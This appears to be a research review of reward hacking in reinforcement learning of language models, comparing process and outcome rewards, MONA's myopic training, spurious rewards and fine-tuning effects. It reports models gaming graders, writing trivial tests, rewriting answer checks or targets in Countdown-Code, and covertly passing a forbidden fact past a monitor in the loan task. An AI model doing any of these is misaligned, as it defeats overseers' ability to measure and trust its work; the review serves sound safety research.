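With Delta, each step therefore gets credit for its own process score but not for those of later steps, so padding the end of a solution doesn't increase the credit earlier steps get. Every step still gets the reward for a correct answer.

The failed run and the successful ones used the same PRM, so its faults alone can't explain the collapse. The way training added up its scores also mattered. The ORM run supports this reading. The ORM was also a learned model built from the same base model, but it scored each solution only once, so there was nothing to gain from repetition.

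Other ways of combining the scores can also be exploited. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey from June 2026, cites work that substantially reduced PRM hacking by crediting a step with the minimum of its future rewards instead of their sum. But a minimum can fail too. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition problems with a PRM's scores as the only reward. One of their PRMs rated a solution by its weakest step, and within 100 training steps the model earned a perfect score from it by writing one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Accuracy fell to zero, but the PRM had no bad step to penalize because the sentence contained no mistake.

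With a second PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 4%. When the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so that share came from style.

Tiwari and colleagues showed that a model can game a process reward even when no test has a loophole and the result earns no reward. Their runs don't show that process rewards are easier to game than outcome rewards, because they had no outcome arm and such a small model might have learned little from an outcome reward on problems this hard.

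Similar failures occur outside mathematics. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), video-editing agents received an outcome reward plus a process reward for good habits, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting. After 30 updates, the process reward was still rising while the outcome reward fell. The agents ended up performing worse than agents trained on the outcome reward alone on all but one type of task, probably because they used their limited number of interactions on the habits instead of the edit. Phasing out the process reward between updates 20 and 30 restored performance to about the level of outcome-only training on the three task types compared. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write critiques and raised its process reward by repeating the same critique while its outcome reward declined.

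### A process-only run that collapsed

The runs with added rewards do not show what happens when a process reward replaces the outcome reward. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter base model with each reward separately on 20,000 mathematics problems. Their PAPO method combines the two rewards, but the separate runs are more useful for attribution.

In the outcome arm, a rule-based checker compared the final answer with the correct one. In the process arm, the language model GPT-OSS-20B scored the solution 0, 0.5 or 1 using a rubric and a reference solution. It scored the reasoning as a whole instead of step by step, so its score is a process reward only in a loose sense.

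The process arm reached 44.0% accuracy on a set of olympiad problems during the first 300 training steps. Its solutions then grew longer while accuracy stagnated. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, and the reward climbed to its maximum. The outcome arm peaked at 46.3% and finished at 43.0%.

Samples from the collapsed model show what the judge was rewarding. On a problem about finding all positive integers $n$ such that $n^2+1$ divides $n!+1$, the model started sensibly, but in all three samples it switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors, solved that, and gave its answer. When the model got stuck, it fell back on a tidy solution that the judge had rewarded.

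An evaluator who stopped this run at step 200 would have seen nothing wrong. Training steps differ in size between studies, so this doesn't mean that Mang and colleagues' rubric-trained model was about to collapse. But their comparison can't rule that out, and neither can any other comparison that ends while reward and accuracy are still rising together.

The judge had seemed trustworthy when Tan and colleagues compared it with three people applying the same rubric to 500 solutions from the base model. It matched their majority verdict 91.2% of the time overall and 94.6% of the time on the 332 solutions with correct answers. It therefore matched only about 85% of the time on the 168 without correct answers, the kind of solution in which the exploit later appeared. The check also didn't cover the unusual solutions that the model produced after further training.

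### Reward type and grader type

A program graded the results in one arm, and a learned model graded the reasoning in the other. Because the arms differed in the type of grader as well as in what was graded, the collapse doesn't show that process rewards are easier to game.

| What the reward depends on | A program grades | A learned model grades |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | Answer checks, unit tests | ORMs |
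| Steps or reasoning | Proof checkers, in formal mathematics | PRMs, rubric judges |

The two studies that swapped one reward for the other, by Mang and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues, both compared answer checks with rubric judges. Let $Y$ be whatever rate an experiment measures. The difference they observed is the sum of two effects:

$$\underbrace{Y(\text{reasoning, model})-Y(\text{result, model})}_{\text{what is graded}}+\underbrace{Y(\text{result, model})-Y(\text{result, program})}_{\text{who grades}}.$$

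Neither study has an arm in which a learned model grades only the result, so neither can separate the effect of rewarding the process from the effect of using a learned judge. This confound may make process rewards look worse when the judge is easy to fool, and better when the judge passes on knowledge from a stronger teacher.

Some evidence suggests that the kind of grader matters. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models gamed language-model judges on instruction-following and health questions, neither of which involved step-by-step marking of mathematics. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in R1's reasoning training because they can be gamed. Uesato and colleagues' five-example arms point the other way, since a learned grader of results produced cleaner reasoning than the program did.

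Some control runs by Tan and colleagues suggest that the labels "process" and "outcome" don't capture the main problem. They kept the outcome reward but replaced the judge's score with the length of the solution, which a program can count perfectly. When long solutions earned credit whether or not they were correct, accuracy ended at 1.7%. When length counted only among correct solutions, accuracy ended at 40.5%. So accuracy can collapse without a learned grader, but only if wrong answers can earn reward and the reward depends on something easy to inflate.

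The same judge that failed as the only reward was harmless, and even useful, once its scores could no longer raise the reward for wrong answers. Multiplying its score by the outcome reward prevented the collapse and gave a peak of 46.7%. The full PAPO method, which uses the judge only to rank correct solutions against each other, reached 51.3%. Replacing the judge's scores with random ones gave worse results than the outcome reward alone, so the judge's scores did contain information about quality.

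This favors using both rewards for mathematics, where a correct answer is hard to fake, so the answer check can help prevent the model from exploiting the judge. It is less reassuring for coding agents, because a hack that exploits a loophole in the tests passes the outcome check, and only the judge can then catch it.

### From wrong steps to misbehavior

These experiments measure mistakes in mathematics, unjustified answers and gamed graders, but not deception or sabotage. A model solving a word problem has no test files to edit, logs to falsify or user to mislead.

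Uesato and colleagues expected mathematics to be unusually favorable to outcome rewards. A wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding correct answers also encourages good steps. In other settings, bad behavior can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. If they were right, the small differences in the 2022 study understate how much process rewards could help in those settings.

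More recent evidence also points to a weaker link for agents. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge solutions and rewarded only the final verdict. The models also got better at locating the first wrong step. On agent tasks they improved by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, a smaller and less consistent gain than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that agents often fail because they never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence. Such failures are a problem for step graders, because a grader that looks for bad steps may find none.

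The 2026 studies that directly examine shortcuts or hacking lack one of the two arms. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that reach correct answers to science questions by guessing and verifying. It conjectures that outcome rewards are responsible, since they give the same reward whether a model finds the answer by search or derives it, and it suggests a controlled training experiment as the natural next step.

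*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trains models and measures how often they hack coding tests that no honest program can pass. Two models with different character training went through ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks. On one set of impossible tests, both hacked less than they had before this training. On a second set, one model hacked 0.5% of the time and the other 6.4%. After training that deliberately rewarded hacks, the rates on the second set were 52% and 13%. Rewarding hacks had a much larger effect than ordinary reinforcement learning on code, although the second model's 6.4% was a real increase. No model in the study was trained on a process reward.

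No study from 2026 seems to have trained copies of one model on outcome and process rewards, with the same kind of grader, and then counted reward hacks. OpenAI counted hacks in an experiment with a monitor of the model's reasoning, but the reward still required passing the tests. Experiments on MONA, a method that limits how far back rewards are credited to earlier actions, also measure misbehavior directly.

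## Experiments that change only how far back credit travels

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a Google DeepMind training method that rewards each step for how good it looks at the time and passes no later reward back to it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks where a model can prepare a hack in one step and get the reward from it in another. The paper calls this a multi-step hack, meaning that at least two of its steps are necessary for the high reward.

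### Two objectives and a theorem

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximizes the reward for that step plus the rewards that follow, discounted by $\gamma$:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

MONA drops the sum and adds an overseer's judgment:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i).$$

The immediate reward $r^I$ is often zero until the last step, when it might be the share of tests passed. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model. It can think far ahead but must not look at what happens next.

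Farquhar and colleagues take their definition of a control incentive from earlier work on causal diagrams. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if its action affects the quantity and the quantity affects something that training maximizes. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step $i$ affects the next state and, through it, later ones, and every later reward counts, so the agent has a control incentive on all states and rewards from step $i$ to the end. Under MONA, only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ count, so the incentive covers those two and the state that the action immediately affects.

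The theorem follows almost directly from the objectives. It describes what training rewards but does not guarantee what the trained model does. A MONA agent still has an incentive to make its current step look good to the overseer.

### Writing the tests and then the code

In the main coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem in words, wrote ten tests, and then wrote code. A frozen copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The model could therefore hack the reward by writing correct tests that were trivial to pass. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

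The researchers trained each arm with ten seeds. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was hacking heavily. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times using an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model simply called Python's sorting function. Ordinary training earned more measured reward, but MONA did better on good held-out tests. Models in both arms tried multi-step hacks during training, so the MONA models also had the opportunity to learn them.

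The credit for the test-writing step explains the difference. Let $q$ be the judge's score for the tests and $c$ the reward for the code. Training gave $q$ a tenth of the weight of $c$. Ignoring discounting and some small formatting terms, the test-writing step earned

$$0.1\,q+c\quad\text{under ordinary training, and}\quad 0.1\,q\quad\text{under MONA}.$$

Under ordinary training, easier tests that raise $c$ by 0.05 make up for losing half the judge's scale. The length penalty strengthened this incentive to make tests easy, because easy tests allow very short code. It subtracted between 0.2 and 1.0 from a typical solution's reward, compared with a reward of at most 1 for passing every test. Farquhar and colleagues think the penalty made the hacking in the sorting example particularly strong.

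### The same rewards in both arms

Both arms received exactly the same rewards for the same behavior at every step. With $r$ for those rewards, the experiment estimates

$$Y_s(r,\ \text{credit from the whole episode})-Y_s(r,\ \text{credit from one step}),$$

which is the effect of the optimization horizon. It doesn't estimate the effect of replacing an outcome reward with a process reward. The arm that hacked had a process reward for its tests, and the arm that didn't hack had an outcome reward for its code.

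A defender of process supervision could still cite this result as support, because under MONA the test-writing step learns only from the judge, not from the outcome reward. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), an interview with one of MONA's developers, Lindner says that some people used "process supervision" to mean this. He adds that for reasoning models the term now usually means rewarding individual steps and still optimizing the sum of those rewards. The experiment supports process supervision in the older sense, but it is also evidence that the newer kind may not prevent hacking.

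Filan asked why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner's main explanation was that the judge, though told to check correctness, probably also preferred more thorough tests. The team never tried rewarding correctness alone. If they had, trivial and thorough tests would score the same, and the model's choice would depend on what it tended to write before training. Both arms had the same judge, so the difference in horizon still explains the gap between them. But the low rate of hacking under MONA may depend on this judge and this starting model.

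### Varying the horizon in a gridworld

The researchers tried many horizons in a simpler environment, a 4-by-4 grid where an agent can push two boxes into a hole, although the designers want only one in. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. If it first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole and earn twice the reward.

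Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that pushes in only one box, and added random noise to imitate an overseer who makes mistakes. They varied the optimization horizon from 1 step to the full 50. With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of one step and began to hack as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the agent couldn't do the task at very short horizons but still behaved as intended at intermediate ones, which Lindner put at roughly 5 to 15 steps.

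In a modified grid, blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes. The more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. This is good evidence about the mechanism, because hacking begins once the horizon is long enough to connect blocking the camera with the later reward.

The relationship doesn't have to be smooth in other environments. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one or three steps ahead picks the first path, but an agent that looks two steps ahead picks the second. An experiment with only two horizons could therefore be misleading about what happens between or beyond them.

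The gridworld also helped test whether MONA removes the incentive to hack or only keeps a model from discovering hacks. Farquhar and colleagues started training from an agent that always hacked. MONA removed this behavior in about as many training steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. However, the approval in this test was accurate, and a real overseer's approval would be less accurate.

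### When outcomes return through the approval

In a third environment, a model summarizes a loan application and then makes a decision from the summary alone. It is supposed to leave out one fact about the applicant, although using that fact would raise its reward. Ordinary training taught the model to pass the fact along without a monitor detecting it. The MONA model did not, and it scored about as well as is possible without the fact.

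Farquhar and colleagues then had a frozen model read each summary and make the decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval instead. Although the training horizon was still one step, the model learned to pass on the fact in a way that influenced the frozen model. Shortening the horizon therefore isn't enough if information about outcomes reaches the early step by another route.

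| How far credit travels | Step scores from a judge | Step scores from simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| One step | No multi-step hacking in the coding or loan task | Hacking in the loan task |
| Whole episode | Hacking in both tasks | Not reported |

In every case in the table, the last step also earned an outcome reward. The upper right cell matters for attribution because some process rewards in use, including those based on how often a model succeeds after a given step, reintroduce outcomes in a similar way.

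A human overseer could make a similar mistake without running a simulation. Filan argues that the danger comes from an overseer who can predict that a preparatory step will lead to high reward but can't see that it will do so in a bad way. An overseer who predicted less or understood more would not approve the step. Lindner thinks this middle case is unlikely when a person thinks through a plan, but agrees it could arise if a prediction market supplied the approval.

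The coding and loan experiments have no arm in which credit travels across the whole episode but no result earns a reward. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) come close in *Stop Summation*. They trained models on mathematics problems using only a PRM's step scores and compared two ways of combining them. In one, each step received the sum of its own score and all later ones. In the other, each step up to and including the worst one received the worst step's score, and later steps received nothing.

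In an invented example, a solution opens with two general planning steps scored 0.8 each, followed by a calculation scored 0.3 and an error scored −0.9. If each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores, the four steps get 1.0, 0.2, −0.6 and −0.9, so training reinforces the planning even though the solution fails. Under the minimum rule, every step gets −0.9.

With sums, training collapsed almost immediately, and the models learned to plan without solving the problem. With minimums, they performed about as well as models trained on verified answers, in 30% as many training steps. Cheng and colleagues still found other hacks, including solutions cut down to a single step. Credit traveled back to earlier steps under both rules, so a long horizon alone was not enough to cause the collapse.

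### A monitoring reward with the wrong sign

In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitoring reward, so the model earned more for mentioning the forbidden fact openly. The results were qualitatively the same. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still passed the fact on covertly without mentioning it.

Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already unlikely to mention the fact before reinforcement learning began. Because it almost never did, it had almost no chance to earn the reversed reward. If the reward had not been reversed by accident, it would have been natural to conclude that the penalty taught the model to hide the fact.

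The starting model's habits therefore seem to explain why the model hid the fact, but not why it used it. The reward for correct decisions explains why it used the fact, because the MONA model started with the same habits and did not learn to pass the fact on. A single accidental run is weak evidence about the size of either effect, but it shows how a researcher can blame a reward for behavior that would have appeared under the opposite reward.

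### Too little training can look like safety

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) revisited the gridworld. In the data released with the original study, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked in 91.5% of episodes and the MONA agent in 0.0%. Because Heath took these figures from the released files, they confirm what the original runs found but don't show that new runs would give the same result. According to Heath, the ordinary agent optimized only the environment's reward, while the MONA agent also received approval. If so, the two agents differed in more than horizon, and the comparison is less clean than the coding experiment.

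Heath's new experiments replaced the accurate approval with a learned overseer made of two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behavior and the other predicting hacking. The agent's reward was the difference between their predictions. The best run had no hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of episodes and did neither in about 88%. In the released MONA data, the agent did what the designers intended in 99.9% of episodes.

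That run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original runs lasted about a million. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most of the new results also come from a single seed. Training an agent with ordinary reinforcement learning for the same 1,536 steps would be an informative check. If that agent didn't hack either, the zero would not be evidence about the learned overseer.

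The same problem can affect comparisons of process and outcome rewards. If a model learns more slowly from one reward, it may look safer at any fixed number of training steps only because it hasn't yet learned to hack. In the MONA coding experiment, both models were writing better code after 300 to 400 steps. The only early warning was that the ordinary model's tests were narrower. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of each word, its tests contained only single words or nothing, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences.

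Undertraining probably doesn't explain MONA's main results, because the MONA models became competent at the coding and loan tasks. But Lindner suspects that stronger training might have taught the MONA model to pick up accidental traces of the forbidden fact in its own summaries.

Longer training can directly test whether a model hacks less only because it is learning more slowly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models trained on an easier set of coding problems hacked less. Extending every run from 400 to 800 steps barely changed hacking or performance, so the lower rate was probably not due to stopping too soon. Even a stable rate isn't conclusive, since the process-only run by Tan and colleagues collapsed after step 600.

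### From two steps to many hours

The number of steps in a task is separate from how far back training passes credit. A developer could train a model on day-long tasks and still credit each step only with its own score. In practice, developers often use outcome rewards for long tasks. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to do long tasks in a computer terminal, gives one score at the end of each chunk of an attempt. Most experiments with process rewards use short mathematics solutions. Comparing an agent trained on long tasks with outcome rewards to a model trained on short solutions with process rewards would confuse the effect of the reward with the effect of task length.

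Longer tasks can produce more hacking even when nothing about training changes. *SpecBench* (2026) found that its measure of reward hacking rose with the size of the program a model had to write. It attributes this to the number of interactions between a program's parts growing much faster than the number of tests. The effects of other task features can also be mistaken for an effect of length. For example, the jump that Thaman found at five-step chains coincided with a change in grading.

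Difficulty is another such feature. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play three puzzles at five levels of difficulty. For most models and puzzles, the models hacked more often at harder levels. Harder Tower of Hanoi puzzles are also longer, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed. But the researchers made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, which can only shorten the game. Changing difficulty this way can separate its effect from that of length.

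Both of MONA's main language-model tasks had only two steps, although its theorem holds for any number and its gridworld episodes had up to 50. Lindner told Filan that the team had started with much more complex tasks, but the models didn't explore sensible strategies well enough for training to work. He sees the experiments as models of particular failures and says nobody would build a coding agent this way.

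Farquhar and colleagues also tried a longer task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the learning setup, including the much longer episodes. Ordinary training may therefore fail to teach some multi-step hacks for the same reason that it struggles to teach long honest plans. The three main environments were also designed to bring out hacking, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary training causes it elsewhere.

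It is also hard to decide what counts as a step. Lindner suggests that a developer might let an agent work for an hour and ask whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take hours, recorded several attempted exploits that needed 30 to 40 actions or more. None of them earned any reward, but an exploit of that length might fit within an hour. If the hour counts as one step, MONA gives no protection against such an exploit. Shorter steps would separate the exploit's preparation from its reward, but the overseer would have to judge many small actions whose purpose may not yet be clear.

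### Hacks that fit within one step

Even in the two-step coding task, MONA did not rule out one kind of hack, in which a model could write good tests and then write code that looked up the expected answer for each one. Some models did this, more often under ordinary training than under MONA, and the team used the length penalty to discourage it.

Critics can argue that this limitation covers much of the cheating seen in real training runs. For example, a model can, in a single step, submit a program that exits before the tests run. If the tests determine the reward for that step, the exploit receives the same reward under MONA as under ordinary training, so preventing it requires a better grader, whatever the optimization horizon.

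Lindner replies that single-step hacks are easier to detect and fix. A model has fewer ways to mislead an overseer in one step than in ten, and it can't first lead the overseer into an unfamiliar situation. Farquhar and colleagues call this a pragmatic argument, and it depends on developers choosing steps small enough to evaluate accurately. Any test of MONA on realistic tasks should count single-step and multi-step hacks separately, because the total exploit rate could stay high even if MONA had removed every multi-step hack.

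## Same reward, different starting model or data

If two models train on the same outcome reward and only one learns to cheat, the reward alone can't explain the cheating. Some of the clearest evidence that the starting model matters comes from training on rewards that carry no information about the answer.

### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with several rewards and kept the other settings the same. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

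| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing; a coin flip decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, but they did little for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse.

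Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its solutions although it had no way to run the code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to more than 90%. The researchers also produced much of the gain without any training. Making every solution begin with a sentence about using Python raised Qwen's accuracy by 15.0 points, but it lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

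### Clipping, contamination and model strength

The training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem, then makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If the rewards are random, these changes cancel out on average, so it is unclear why random rewards would reinforce anything.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. Once the probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, clipping ignores further pushes in that direction but still allows pushes back. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping restrains movement both ways. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so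 only the lower limit has an effect, and it pushes the probability back up. Clipping therefore favors outputs the model already produces most of the time.

Experiments disagree about whether clipping matters under random rewards. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, and performance rose or fell by chance across seeds. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens and that runs without it often improved. They also calculate that the ordinary learning signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio does not settle the question, because under random rewards the larger signal averages out to zero, while a small bias from clipping can accumulate over many updates.

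Another explanation is contamination: the test problems were already in the model's pretraining data. Wu and colleagues showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. On a newer test, both rates were zero. They then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise hypothesizes that such rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve memorized answers.

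However, the arithmetic test differed from the MATH-500 experiments in more than contamination. Its problems were of a different kind, and its correct reward gave partial credit for near misses, which the MATH-500 experiments did not. Random rewards may also have failed there because of the problems' difficulty.

Chen and colleagues favor an explanation based on model strength. If most of a model's attempts are correct, random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. Let $G$ be the number of attempts at a problem and $n_c$ the number that are correct. Compared with correct rewards, random ones cost the correct attempts an average of

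$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

in reward relative to the group's average. With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But this loss always equals the whole advantage that correct rewards would have given those attempts. The formula therefore explains why strong models train more smoothly on random rewards better than it explains why they improve.

Their experiments show that the effect isn't unique to Qwen. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs went from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random rewards, before the run became unstable. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test problems, did not improve as much, so contamination doesn't guarantee a gain. It could still have contributed to the Llama result, because Chen and colleagues note signs of contamination in both the base model and its teacher.

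### Two learners, one set of responses

A stronger model also writes better responses, so its training data differ even when the reward rule is the same. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the other from 5 billion tokens into the next stage, which used more carefully selected data. Each checkpoint wrote responses to arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned the responses random rewards. They then trained each checkpoint on each set of responses, so both saw identical responses with identical rewards. They repeated each combination of checkpoint and response set 16 times.

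| Who wrote the responses | Learner | Starting accuracy (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set, so response quality can't fully explain the results. Nor can memorized answers, since the problems were synthetic. But chance strongly affects the averages. In the second row, the single best run contributes about 4.2 of the 4.5 points. When Mao and colleagues let models generate their own responses during training, the mean gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points across 12 later-stage checkpoints.

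In the same study, two OLMo checkpoints both started at 3.5% accuracy and trained with the same reward for correct answers, but one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. This complicates any attempt to adjust for capability, because a comparison that matched models on starting accuracy would have treated these two as equivalent.

These results all concern accuracy rather than misbehavior, and no model in them exploited a loophole. The cause of the gains from random rewards is still in dispute. Gupta and Joshi (2026) leave the question open in their survey, *Checking the Checkers*, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. They also count 46 studies that trained a model with automatically checked or similar rewards, 44 of which used a Qwen model, so much of what researchers believe about such rewards may depend on one family of starting models.

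### One cheating example in 80

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on hacking. A model must combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the code that checks the answer. The training reward depends on whether the check passes, so the model can earn it by rewriting the check or changing the target. The researchers separately tested whether the expression solved the original problem, but never used that result as a reward.

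Of the eight models first trained directly with this outcome reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle instead.

Next, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions for the models to imitate. It occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. As is common practice, they kept every solution that passed the check, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. The researchers fine-tuned the six resistant models on this set and then applied the same reinforcement learning as before.

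All six began reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peaks, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 96.3% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B barely hacked.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems. Fine-tuning on o4-mini's honest solutions therefore did not cause the change. The two runs had the same original model and reward, and differed in about one fine-tuning example in 80.

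A model's resistance to hacking also depended on its fine-tuning data. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama-3.2-3B now ended up hacking about 80% of the time at every level, and it reached that rate sooner at the higher levels. The 5% set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than in the first experiment, but they made up a larger share of the data.

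The fine-tuning data may also determine which exploit a model uses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned on examples of o4-mini's hacks, almost always disabled the check, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from the reward alone, always changed the target. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

### Finding exploits and using them

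After learning to hack rewards, some models do so in new situations more readily than others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty grader. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13.

| Model after fine-tuning | Exploit rate when asked to hack | Exploit rate when not asked |
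|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Below 5% |

This comes close to measuring opportunity and propensity separately. If the rate on request roughly measures opportunity, the two models could find about as many exploits, but GPT-OSS used about 70% of its chances without being asked and Qwen 3 used less than 15%. This fine-tuning used no outcome reward, although earlier training could have produced the difference.

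EleutherAI had turned to fine-tuning because Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, under reinforcement learning. It speculates that the two findings have the same cause, but it couldn't test this because it had not yet trained GPT-OSS the same way. The results for Qwen3-8B also show why it is risky to call a model family safe. EleutherAI had trouble getting this model to hack, but it hacked heavily in Countdown-Code after fine-tuning on a few cheating examples.

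### Reading about hacking

A model may learn to reward hack without seeing any examples of it. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic with two sets of invented documents. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said that Claude never does it. Both discussed it in similar terms, and neither demonstrated a hack. The researchers continued training pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to exaggerate, mislead or otherwise game the stated goal.

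| Model | No documents | "Claude hacks" | "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| A Haiku base model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The first set of documents didn't increase hacking in one model of the series, and the second set didn't reduce it in another. Both sets were very large, at 150 million tokens for the first and 92 million for the second. Later training of the kind Anthropic uses for its products eliminated the rare attempts to overwrite tests and left only small differences in milder behavior. Ordinary web pages about reward hacking probably have a weaker effect than these documents, but nobody has measured how much weaker.

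### More hacking from honest answers

Another experiment shows that hacking can increase even when a model trains only on honest answers. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems, each with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. When instructed to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, the model hacked 28% of the time.

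They then kept only honest solutions, checked many of them by hand, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146. When they left the instruction in the prompt, the model hacked less afterward. When they removed it, the model hacked more on new problems of the same kind than it had before the fine-tuning. The answers were equally honest in both versions.

The written reasoning probably explains this. In half of the honest solutions, the model mentioned the test cases, and in 32% it said it intended to pass them. In one, it considered adding a workaround for the wrong cases but then wrote the correct function. Without the instruction, nothing in the prompt accounted for such reasoning, so the model may have learned to think about passing tests by default. Fine-tuning on the answers without the reasoning would test this directly.

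Training on the same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often before training. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in.

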